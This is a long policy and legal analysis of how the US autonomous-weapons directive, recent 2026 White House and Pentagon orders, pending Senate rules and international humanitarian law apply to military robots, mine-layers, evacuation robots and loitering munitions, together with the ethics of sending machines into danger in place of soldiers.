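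Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review. The first is a semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode. The second is an operator-supervised weapon that defends a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or overwhelming attack. The third is an operator-supervised weapon that defends an uncrewed vehicle or vessel on operations. The second and third kinds may engage only equipment, so a turret that picked out enemy soldiers by itself would not be exempt. The fourth is an autonomous weapon that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a radio beam that stalls an engine.

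A weapon exempt from senior review must still meet the human-judgment standard and pass its tests. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defense secretary can waive the review for a weapon that isn't exempt, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the testing rules or the duty to design for human judgment.

Army units receive prototype robots early, so the definition of fielding matters. Fielding means operational use and excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so a trial like the one at Fort Polk needs no fielding approval. Taking the same prototypes to war would count as fielding, even if the Army had bought only four.

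Outsiders can't see how officials have applied these rules. The Pentagon would not comment on reviews of specific weapons for DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as sharing little about the subject.

### What the directive leaves out

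The directive excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are. It also excludes cyber capabilities, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand (such as wire-guided missiles), mines, unexploded ordnance, and autonomous systems that are not weapons.

The mine exclusion spares lawyers from having to argue about whether a pressure plate "selects" a target. A mine explodes when triggered, with no further action by the person who laid it, which is close to the definition of an autonomous weapon.

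Whether the directive covers a ground robot depends on what the robot carries. It covers the Hunter Wolf with a machine gun but not the cargo version, although both have the same chassis and may run the same driving software. A unit that replaces a robot's stretcher rack with a gun has therefore created a weapon system that the directive covers.

| Machine | Does the directive apply? | Is senior approval needed? | Does the text settle it? |
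|---|---|---|---|
| Supply truck | No | No | Yes, while it is unarmed |
| Evacuation robot | No | No | Yes, while it is unarmed |
| Robot with a line charge | Unclear | Not if a soldier chooses the lane and orders the firing | No |
| Driverless mine-layer | Not to the mines, and probably not to the vehicle | Probably not | Only for the mines |
| Counter-drone turret guarding an autonomous vehicle | Yes | No, if an operator approves each shot or can stop the turret in time | Yes, when it protects only the vehicle |
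| Target-nominating software | Unclear | Not if a person selects every target | No |
| Hunter-killer loitering munition | Yes | Only if it has a mode for selecting its own targets | Mostly |

Nobody steers a line charge after launch, so it is probably an unguided munition, which the directive excludes. But the exclusion doesn't mention a robot that decides where and when to fire one, and the directive doesn't make clear whether a minefield is a "target". These gaps matter little today because a soldier chooses the lane and gives the order to fire. They would matter if mission autonomy software chose the lane and fired once the smoke was thick enough, because none of the exemptions was written for such a machine. Before the software reaches that stage, the Army would do well to consult the directive's working group, which advises the services on whether a weapon needs senior approval.

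The directive excludes "mines" but does not mention the truck that scatters them, so it is also unclear whether the directive covers the driverless Volcano mine-layer. A robot that only digs ditches or lays wire is more clearly outside the directive, because it carries no weapon.

A person must authorise each shot from the Edda turret on the Sandhills trucks, which makes it semi-autonomous. If the Army let it fire by itself under supervision, the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles would apply. This exemption is broader than the one for crewed vehicles because it doesn't require a sudden or overwhelming attack. But the operator must be able to intervene before the turret does unacceptable damage, and would have only a few seconds to do so when the target is a fast drone.

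During a breach, riflemen are also beside the truck. The exemptions cover bases, crewed platforms and uncrewed vehicles, but not soldiers on foot. If the Army wanted the turret to fire on its own to protect those soldiers, it could not assume that the exemption still applied.

The directive lists cueing potential targets to an operator among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, but the Army could argue that a program on an officer's screen is not a weapon and so is not covered. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software-driven "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. There is a good reason to do so, because this software determines which objects the approver sees. But it is hard to decide which software to include, because mapping and weather programs also influence strikes, and reviewing every such program as a weapon would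 take years.

**The loitering munition** is an attacking weapon, so the exemptions for defence don't cover it. If it has an autonomous mode, it needs both senior approvals, even if an operator selects the target on most missions. A software update that adds this mode can therefore turn an exempt weapon into one that needs review.

### What governs the machines outside it

An unarmed truck must still meet the ordinary rules on buying, testing and safety, including the safety process in military standard 882E. Since June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has also required AI in national security systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". A self-driving truck that nobody could stop would probably not meet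 that requirement.

The same memorandum covers software that nominates targets, whether or not it counts as a weapon. LawAI, a research institute, notes that the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 also requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses. Mines have their own treaty rules and US policy. Lawyers must review a new mine as they would any other new weapon, and the law of war governs how soldiers use it.

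These rules can make an excluded machine safe, but they don't require three senior officials to approve it. That is reasonable for a robot carrying water, but less clearly so for a convoy of heavy trucks on a public road.

### How much judgment is "appropriate"?

The US government defends the word "appropriate" as deliberately flexible. As the Congressional Research Service describes the government's position, no fixed level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation, and different functions of one weapon may need different levels. For example, requiring a person to approve every shot from the turret could leave the truck in the breach undefended against a swarm of drones, while the same requirement would be little hindrance in a strike on a parked truck in a village.

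Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, considers the standard meaningless. If the directive never defines "appropriate", officials can approve almost any arrangement and say it complies. The officer in the earlier example sends a munition to search one valley for 20 minutes. An officer who sent it to search a farming district for six hours would know far less about what it might encounter, but the directive sets no limit on time or area beyond which the officer's judgment is no longer enough.

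Human Rights Watch is right that the word alone rules out very little, but the directive rules out more by requiring weapons to stay within their commander's limits and reviewers to consider the risk to bystanders. However, the commander sets those limits, and if they are wide, they do little to restrict the weapon.

Flexible standards can work when people can see how others have applied them. Judges decide what "reasonable" care means case by case, and drivers and doctors can learn from the published decisions. The Pentagon publishes no such decisions on autonomous weapons. It could publish a few that state the type of target, the longest search time and the kind of area reviewers accepted, without revealing how the weapons work. That would answer much of the objection without imposing one rule on every weapon.

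A vague definition can also exempt a weapon from senior review. An operator might select a formation of ten tanks for attack. A particular formation counts as a "specific target group", so munitions sent against it are semi-autonomous and do not need that review. Before the munitions arrive, the tanks might scatter across several kilometres of woodland where other tanks of the same model are hiding. A munition that attacks the first tank of that model it finds may then hit one that nobody selected.

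The directive doesn't define when a scattered formation stops being a specific target group. Homing munitions can count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely only the selected targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. That is feasible against a column on a road but hard in the woods. The developer could argue that the operator chose the target, in which case the weapon needs no senior review. A critic could argue that the software chose it, which would mean two rounds of approval by three senior officials.

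Just Security argues that the definitions need only an update rather than an overhaul. One modest change would be to treat a group as selected only while the operator or the weapon can still distinguish its members from other vehicles. If the members scatter and the weapon loses track of them, it would have to get a new decision from the operator or break off.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

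Trump's memorandum of 5 June ordered the defense secretary to update the directive and then review it every year. The stated aims are to keep up with AI, adopt it deliberately, and respect the chain of command. The updated directive must also fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes rigorous testing and "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment."

The memorandum doesn't mention the human-judgment standard or order the Pentagon to drop it. Its own term, controllability, would be a weak substitute. An operator could meet it by watching a munition destroy the wrong vehicle and then stopping it from attacking another, since that counts as monitoring the system and taking corrective action. The human-judgment standard also applies to the initial decision to use force.

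Yearly reviews would let officials fix problems like the scattered tanks sooner. The directive, first issued in 2012, has had only one major reissue, in 2023. That reissue changed "human operator", the term in the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon quoted by FAS, to "operator". The change has little effect because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. But yearly reviews could expose developers to several versions of the rules, since weapons take longer than a year to build. Integration work on the Army's uncrewed launcher, for example, should run until about August 2029.

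Sen. Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to warn that a rapid update to the directive could endanger American troops, allies and partners. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. His office listed more specific questions, such as how the directive would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on US troops. He also asked whether an enemy might deliberately cause an accident with such a weapon to turn a host country against American bases. A single strike on an ally's village might have that effect, even if a tribunal later found that enemy spoofing had caused it.

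The update matters more because the Pentagon is removing restrictions that suppliers set. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The AI company Anthropic then refused contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive action against it. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system that troops depend on. This is militarily sound, since a supplier should not be able to switch off a unit's equipment in battle, but it leaves the government's own rules as the main limit on what the software may do.

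### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon also revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without telling the public. All the services use this guidance to choose and approve targets. Bloomberg News obtained access to the new version, which is unclassified but unpublished, and NDTV carries its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The only public edition dates from 2018.

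A new chapter in the doctrine, on the future of targeting, describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war and the advances of America's adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but, according to Bloomberg, doesn't provide them.

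The revision also expands guidance on reducing harm to civilians. The revision came within weeks of the Pentagon announcing an investigation into a strike on an Iranian school that killed an estimated 120 children. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes came from a multiyear review, and Bloomberg could not establish whether they reflected the war with Iran.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This statement and the doctrine don't necessarily conflict, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter is about the future.

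The reply is a limited safeguard, though. The directive doesn't require what the official promised, so the Pentagon could change the practice without amending the directive. The official also didn't define "critical", so the promise might not cover a turret that shoots down a drone on its own, which few people would mind. It might also not cover a munition that picks one tank out of a column, if somebody decided that the critical decision was the order to launch. Doctrine alone can't authorise such a weapon, since the directive's reviews still apply. But staffs train and plan by doctrine, and a staff that expects software to initiate attacks will ask for weapons that can do so.

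### What the Senate wants to put into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its defense policy bill for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June, five days after Trump's memorandum, and included rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. If these rules become law, only Congress could change them, whereas a defense secretary can rewrite a directive. The Arms Control Association reports that the text largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The text also draws on a bill by Sen. Mark Kelly and Rep. Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's aim as keeping humans in authority over lethal force.

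The committee did not propose a ban. It urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", still undefined. But it added features that every covered system must have:

- operators must be able to supervise it, and to intervene or end its operation
- a fail-safe must let a person take manual control
- the people in charge must receive enough data to monitor it
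- it must keep records of the data and logic behind its target selection

The bill would also turn the directive's review process into law, set criteria for testing, and set up a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Recording near misses would be especially useful for robots, because an accident like the drone boat's may have happened several times before without hurting anyone. The Pentagon's independent test office would check that systems work against adaptive opponents, though the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. A separate clause would forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

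These requirements would affect the loitering munition most. The directive lets an autonomous weapon keep attacking without supervision as long as it stays within its limits. Under the Senate's text, a munition that loses its link might have to stop its attack immediately, because nobody could supervise it or take manual control. A court or a Pentagon lawyer might instead accept that the munition was built to allow supervision, even if jamming prevented it. The record-keeping rule would also be hard to meet, because a munition destroys its records when it hits. It would have to transmit them first, which uses bandwidth and can reveal its position.

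Keeping records would add little burden for the turret and the targeting software, since both can store them in a vehicle or a command post. Investigators could use those records to learn whether a wrong shot began with the sensor, the software or the person who approved it.

The provisions were not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that negotiators from the two chambers expected to release the final defence bill within days. Her report covers the bill's export controls on chips and doesn't mention the rules on autonomous weapons. Congress has passed a defence policy bill every year for half a century and will probably do so again, but negotiators often drop provisions that only one chamber has proposed. If they drop these, the defence secretary will remain free to decide how much human judgment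 is appropriate.

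## What do international law and other governments require?

American soldiers must obey the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, regardless of Pentagon policy on human judgment. Its rules apply to every attack, whatever the weapon, even though the diplomats who wrote its treaties did not have robots in mind. Most of the rules are in the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and Additional Protocol I of 1977. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the protocol's rules on attacks as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

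### A fire mission under the law

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) summarises the main rules: armies must distinguish between civilians and combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. These rules would apply to an attack on the tank in the earlier example, which software picked out under the trees in a drone's video.

The principle of distinction allows the gunners to fire only at combatants and military objectives. A tank is plainly a military objective, so the difficulty is confirming that the target is a tank. Article 57 of the protocol obliges whoever plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" the target. In the earlier invented example, about half of the software's nominations were wrong, so an officer who relied on a nomination alone would have verified very little. Feasibility depends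 on the time and equipment available, so the law may require a second look at a parked tank but not at one already firing on the breach force.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Software can estimate how many people are within range of the blast, but the military advantage of destroying a tank depends on the commander's plan. Destroying a tank that covers the lane a company is about to use matters far more than destroying the same tank broken down 20 kilometres away. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit of measurement, so a person has to compare them.

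Precautions include choosing a weapon that will do less harm to civilians and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong. A howitzer attack can't be called off once the gun fires. An operator watching a loitering munition must keep checking the target and abort if, for example, a family walks up to a targeted tank. The officer who launches the munition should consider that a lost link would prevent the operator from doing this.

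These rules are hardest to apply to a munition that picks its own target. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users probably won't know who or what such a weapon will strike, or when and where. That makes it hard to weigh the likely harm before a long search of farmland, where people will come and go after the launch. Lawyers also disagree about whether the whole search is one attack or each strike is a separate attack. If each strike is separate, it isn't clear who weighs the harm before the second one.

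### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the protocol requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty also covers new "means or methods" of warfare, and it begins when a state studies or develops them. But the protocol doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and no outside body checks them. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

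The Army completed legal reviews of its howitzers and shells long before it connected them to recognition software. It is unclear whether this software is a new means of warfare, or whether the American directive covers it. A lawyer reviewing the software would need to know how often it misidentifies tractors as tanks, and in what terrain.

Software updates make legal review harder. Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 commits the country to an Article 36 review when it acquires a system. According to The Cove, lawyers are still debating whether targeting software needs another review when developers retrain or replace the underlying model. It seems reasonable to require one for a new recognition model but not for a change to the route-finding software.

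### Mines laid by robots

Two treaties restrict mines. The United States has joined Amended Protocol II of 1996, which regulates all landmines, but not the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines.

Amended Protocol II has stricter rules for "remotely-delivered" mines, a term that depends on how the mine reaches the ground, not on where the operator is. It covers mines delivered by artillery or rockets or dropped from an aircraft, and excludes those that a land-based system throws less than 500 metres. The driverless Volcano scatters its mines beside the truck, so they probably fall outside the stricter rules even if its operator is in another country. The same mines would come under those rules if a drone dropped them.

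If the army used the drone to lay mines, it would have to give civilians effective warning unless circumstances did not permit it. At least 90 per cent of any anti-personnel mines would have to destroy themselves within 30 days of being laid, and a backup mechanism would have to ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still worked after 120 days. The equivalent rule for anti-vehicle mines applies only "to the extent feasible".

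The army must record where its mines are and is responsible for clearing them after the fighting, whichever machine lays them. The Volcano's automatic log should help with both if its coordinates are accurate.

The Ottawa Convention defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode through "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A charge that a soldier watches and sets off by remote control is therefore not an anti-personnel mine. If the army replaced the soldier with software that fired whenever a camera detected someone, the same charge would fit the definition.

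Britain has joined the Ottawa Convention, which complicates its work with the United States on the driverless Volcano. An older Volcano canister holds five anti-tank mines and one anti-personnel mine, while a newer one holds only anti-tank mines. British troops may not use the older canister. The convention also forbids them to "assist" anyone in laying banned mines, but Britain declared when it joined that merely taking part in an operation with an ally who uses such mines is not assistance. A British engineer serving on an American staff might rely on that declaration, though this would be much harder if the engineer had programmed the route of a truck loaded with the older canisters.

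Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which are among the states most exposed to Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the convention, and their withdrawals had all taken effect by the end of February 2026. Olivia Le Poidevin of Reuters attributes the withdrawals to Russian threats. The five countries may now lay anti-personnel mines, including by robot, but they are still parties to Amended Protocol II. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the convention. This is legally doubtful because the convention has no suspension clause, and if a state is at war when its notice period ends, its withdrawal cannot take effect until the war ends.

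### When is an evacuation robot an ambulance?

The First Geneva Convention protects "transports of wounded and sick" from attack in the same way as mobile medical units. Additional Protocol I defines a medical transport as "any means of transportation" that one side's authorities have assigned exclusively to medical work. Neither treaty requires a driver or medic aboard, so a robot can qualify.

The word "exclusively" is a bigger obstacle, because the Army wants its last-mile robots to take ammunition forward and bring casualties back. The protocol does allow a vehicle to serve temporarily as a medical transport, as long as it does only medical work during that time. On that reading, a commander could unload the ammunition, assign the robot to medical duty and mark it with a red cross. The robot would then be protected on the return trip, although it would have been a lawful target while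 carrying ammunition. The First Convention's article on transports doesn't contain the word "exclusively", so a state outside the protocol, such as the United States, could argue for a looser test.

The enemy would still have to notice the change. Regulations annexed to the protocol recommend painting the red part of the emblem over black primer so that infrared instruments can recognise it. That may help a drone pilot see the emblem at night, but not if the robot is covered in mud. Software that selects its own targets would also need to recognise the emblem, and an army that hadn't tested whether it could would have trouble showing that it had taken feasible precautions.

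A medical transport can lose its protection if its owner uses it for "acts harmful to the enemy". Driving a robot by camera should not count as such an act, but sending the video to the artillery probably would, because it could reveal enemy positions. It is less clear whether the robot would lose protection if its lidar mapped the route while it carried a casualty and the unit used that map for an ammunition run the next night. It is also unclear whether the robot may carry a gun, because the rule that lets medics carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients refers to personnel, and a robot has none aboard. Mounting a remotely operated heavy machine gun on it would almost certainly forfeit the protection.

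If the robot doesn't qualify, the enemy may attack it as a military vehicle but may not deliberately target the wounded on it. Lawyers disagree about how much weight an attacker must give them. The protocol's proportionality rule mentions only civilians. In its 2016 commentary on the First Convention, the Red Cross argues that wounded soldiers should count too, while the Pentagon has taken the opposite view in its law-of-war manual.

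Armies must also take "all possible measures" to collect the wounded and ensure their adequate care. A robot without a medic can only collect them, so a commander with a safe ambulance available should not treat the robot as a full substitute.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including Amended Protocol II. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

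Many governments want a two-tier protocol. Switzerland described the tiers as "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others" in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of a September session. *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft from December, shows how the tiers would work. It would ban autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the law of armed conflict. It would also ban using an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be "anticipated and limited" as that law requires.

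For the rest, the draft asked states to limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements a weapon could undertake by itself. It also said that people should be able to switch the weapon off in time, or that it should disable itself, and that it should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. The Army's hunter-killer munition would probably fall in this second tier if it had an autonomous mode. A 20-minute search of one valley could meet the limits on duration and area, though the draft gave no figures.

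The bans would change less than they seem to, because existing law already prohibits weapons that cannot comply with it. Most of what was new in the draft was in the second tier, where the limits were worded with "should".

The expert group adopted a non-binding final report on 5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it. The group removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* adds that the United States sought flexibility on how people exercise judgment.

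In den Bosch had already cut a paragraph asking states not to make, buy, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply with the law. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted the text as a basis for further work.

The group also changed the key phrase from "human judgement and control" in the December draft to "control and human judgment" in the September text. Human Rights Watch (2026) had wanted "human" attached to both nouns, since "control" alone could mean control by software. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text specifies that people exercise the control. The practical difference is therefore probably small.

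The definition of an autonomous weapon matters more for the Army's packages. According to another United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. His explanation of the phrase "specific group of targets" closely matches the American directive's distinction between a particular formation and a whole class of target, so it would not settle the earlier example of ten scattered tanks either.

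### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's parties met from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the report. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and that Russian objections over procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled.

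On 21 November, the parties gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. The group's previous mandate was only to formulate elements of one. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. But a country that opposed a treaty in November can oppose it again in 2028, and the Army plans to field its first autonomous systems before then, without any new international rules.

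Counts of the treaty's supporters vary because they measure different things. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 countries, 70 of them members of the convention. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site citing the Guardian, reports that more than 100 states favoured a new treaty and that Ukraine supported or was willing to accept one. Ukraine's position is notable because it uses more of these machines in combat than most countries.

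Seventy of the convention's 128 parties are a majority, which is enough under Article 8 to call a conference on a new protocol. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol in the same way as the original convention, which states agreed by consensus. The supporters could also write a treaty outside the convention, as the states behind the Ottawa Convention did. Such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, and the largest military powers probably would not join.

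The UN General Assembly, which doesn't need consensus, passed resolutions on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023 and 166 to 3 a year later. In October 2026, 163 states in its disarmament committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. These votes show how isolated the opponents are, but they create no legal duties, and voting for a resolution commits a state to much less than joining a treaty.

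The Red Cross wants binding rules that go further than the September text. These would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. ICRC (2026) also proposes limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are "military objectives by nature". Tanks and howitzers qualify by nature, while a farm truck becomes a military objective only when soldiers use it to carry shells. Under this rule, a munition could find and attack tanks by itself, but a person would have to select the truck. The rule fits what machines can recognise, since a camera can identify a tank's shape but can't easily identify what is under a tarpaulin. However, the rule would benefit armies that move supplies in civilian vehicles, so an enemy might switch to them.

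### How other governments describe human control

Many campaigners and governments favour "meaningful human control", a phrase with no agreed definition. The Cove counts the 42 countries of the 2025 statement among the phrase's advocates. But the passages that Automated Decision Research quotes from the statement are about starting negotiations, so backing the statement doesn't prove that a country favours the phrase.

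The table gives the wording that several governments and NATO have used. The British, Australian and NATO entries come from The Cove. Russia's comes from its September 2026 statement, as recorded in a machine transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. China's comes from a position paper it submitted to the Geneva talks in 2018.

| Government or alliance | Wording | What it leaves open |
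|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | "appropriate human oversight"; "context-appropriate human involvement" | Whether a person must choose each target |
| Australia | AI must be lawful, follow "values-based principles" and have "proportionate controls" | What a commander must check before accepting an AI recommendation |
| NATO | "appropriate levels of judgment and care"; "clear human responsibility" | Who exercises the judgment, and when |
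| Russia | "specific forms and methods" of human control "should be left up to states" | Almost everything |
| China | Lists "impossibility for termination" among the features of the weapons it is concerned about | Most weapons that an operator can switch off |

Britain also uses the phrase "meaningful human control", but its 2022 policy accepts that people can control a weapon by setting its operating limits in advance. Britain could therefore let software select some targets without changing its published wording. Its position is closer to the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" than the word "meaningful" suggests.

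Russia told the conference's preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons had big advantages for complying with the law. China called for a mandate that everyone could accept. China's 2018 list leaves out most weapons that armies are likely to buy, since few commanders would want a weapon they couldn't stop.

### Allies on the same mission

The Cove describes an Australian commander who receives a strike recommendation from an ally's model, with a confidence score of 0.94. The ally's intelligence team, whom the commander has never met, has watched the target for 16 hours. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the Australian legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander asks the legal officer whether they are operating to the ally's standard or Australia's.

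Suppose the ally is the United States and the model has identified a truck parked in a village as carrying rockets. An American officer could reasonably conclude that 16 hours of work by the intelligence team, followed by a commander's approval, is an appropriate level of human judgment. A British officer might accept that for a truck in open country but want somebody to watch this one until impact because people live nearby. An Australian officer has no published standard for relying on the model and has to work from the protocol's duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. If the truck isn't moving and a drone can take a second look in ten minutes, the Australian may refuse to approve the strike until then.

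All three accept distinction, proportionality and precautions, but disagree about how much checking is enough. The American commander could wait for the drone or have an American battery fire at once. If the battery fired, the Australian refusal would not change what happens to the village.

The allies could settle this before the operation by agreeing on the minimum checks for each type of target. Applying the strictest country's standard to every strike would slow them all, even strikes on tanks in open country, where the three officers would probably agree. Letting each country apply its own standard is quicker, but disputed missions will then tend to go to whichever ally requires the fewest checks.

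## Should dangerous military jobs be handed to machines?

The three allied officers in the last example disagreed about how much risk to impose on villagers. Officers who want robots to do the breaching start by considering the risk to their own soldiers.

In *How autonomous tech can make combat engineering safer*, US Army captain Hamilton (2025) writes that the military "must prioritize" machines that can breach obstacles by remote control or on their own. At the time, robots could find obstacles for engineers on foot but could not place the explosive charges. Sampson reports that sixteen months later, Oregon National Guard engineers used a drone to carry a live Bangalore torpedo, an explosive-filled tube, to a wire obstacle.

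Command Sgt. Maj. Wilkens said the purpose of the Sandhills experiments was to be "able to trade robots for sappers", according to MilitarySpot. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, wants robots to go first "so that the first thing that the enemy sees is not American soldiers" (The Washington Times, 2026). John said Gibbs's office aims to take soldiers out of harm's way "when possible".

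Col. Justin Pritchard, who commands an engineer brigade in Texas, comes closest to claiming a moral duty. "We have an obligation to leverage technology to breach deadly obstacles," he said in the U.S. Army's *Innovating warfighting*. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued for such a duty in *Moral Predators* (2010), saying that a commander should not expose subordinates to a lethal risk that does nothing to achieve a worthwhile goal, unless avoiding it would be unjust or make the world worse. He was defending remotely piloted aircraft and did not extend the argument to weapons that choose their own targets.

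The duty holds only if the machine does the job well enough. In an invented example, engineers lose two people on average in opening a lane and leave a live mine in 5 per cent of lanes, while robots lose nobody but leave a mine in 25 per cent. If a missed mine kills four of the troops who follow, the average number of deaths per lane is 2 + 0.05 × 4, or 2.2, with engineers and 0.25 × 4, or one, with robots. The averages are equal if a missed mine kills ten people, which could happen if it traps a company under fire. If it kills more than ten, sending robots would protect the engineers, but more tank crew members would die than engineers would be saved.

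A commander who has a reliable mine-clearing robot needs a good reason to send a sapper instead. But nobody can tell how often commanders should use the robot until the Army measures how many mines its robots miss.

### Can a machine afford to hold fire?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could behave better than frightened soldiers. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so its designers can make it hold fire until it has clearly identified a target, even if the delay gets it destroyed. Arkin also cites a US Army mental-health survey from Iraq in 2006, in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians, for example by kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily.

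A sentry who sees somebody approaching at dusk with a long object may have seconds to decide whether it is a rifle, and may die if the guess is wrong. An armed robot could let the person come close enough to see that the object is a shovel.

A robot can safely wait before firing only while nobody else depends on it. If the turret on a breaching truck waits, the riflemen beside it are put at risk. An operator kilometres away can also wait safely, so this argument supports moving people out of danger but doesn't show that software should make the decision to fire.

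Being out of danger doesn't guarantee restraint either. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The drone's crew was in no danger, but those responsible for the strike believed the car they were watching carried a bomb meant for troops at the airport. A machine built to protect others could make the same mistake given the same false warning.

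### Does lower risk make force easier to choose?

If robots keep soldiers out of danger, governments may be quicker to use force. Opinion polls can't test this. A Pew Research Center poll in May 2015 found that 58 per cent of Americans approved of drone strikes on extremists abroad, but it didn't measure whether they would have approved of the same attacks by other means.

Political scientists James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke used survey experiments to test whether drones increase Americans' support for military operations. They describe the experiments in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015) and *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018). They randomly assigned participants different accounts of a proposed operation, varying a few details such as whether it used drones or ground troops, and asked whether they supported it. They found that drones could increase support compared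 with ground troops, though the effects were not uniform.

If, for example, 60 per cent of 1,000 people support the drone version and 50 per cent of another 1,000 support the version with troops, the gap is ten points, with a margin of error of about four points. Because the participants were assigned a version at random, the difference between drones and troops probably caused the gap. But the result doesn't mean that governments would start 10 per cent more wars. Participants risk nothing by giving an opinion on a story, whereas a president also hears from generals and allies, has secret information and must live with the consequences.

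There is less evidence about governments, but one case directly supports the objection. US law gives a president 60 days to get approval from Congress after sending forces into hostilities. When that period ran out during the 2011 air campaign in Libya, the Obama administration argued that the operations did not amount to "hostilities", partly because American forces faced little danger. The lower risk to soldiers helped the administration continue the campaign without Congress's approval. Congress could close this gap by applying the same deadline to uncrewed forces.

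Machines may also make it easier to keep a crisis from escalating. In wargames that Erik Lin-Greenberg ran for *Wargame of Drones* (2022), national security professionals showed more restraint when the enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down an aircraft with people aboard. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the likely deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Using a drone may have made it easier both to fly the surveillance mission and to decide not to retaliate.

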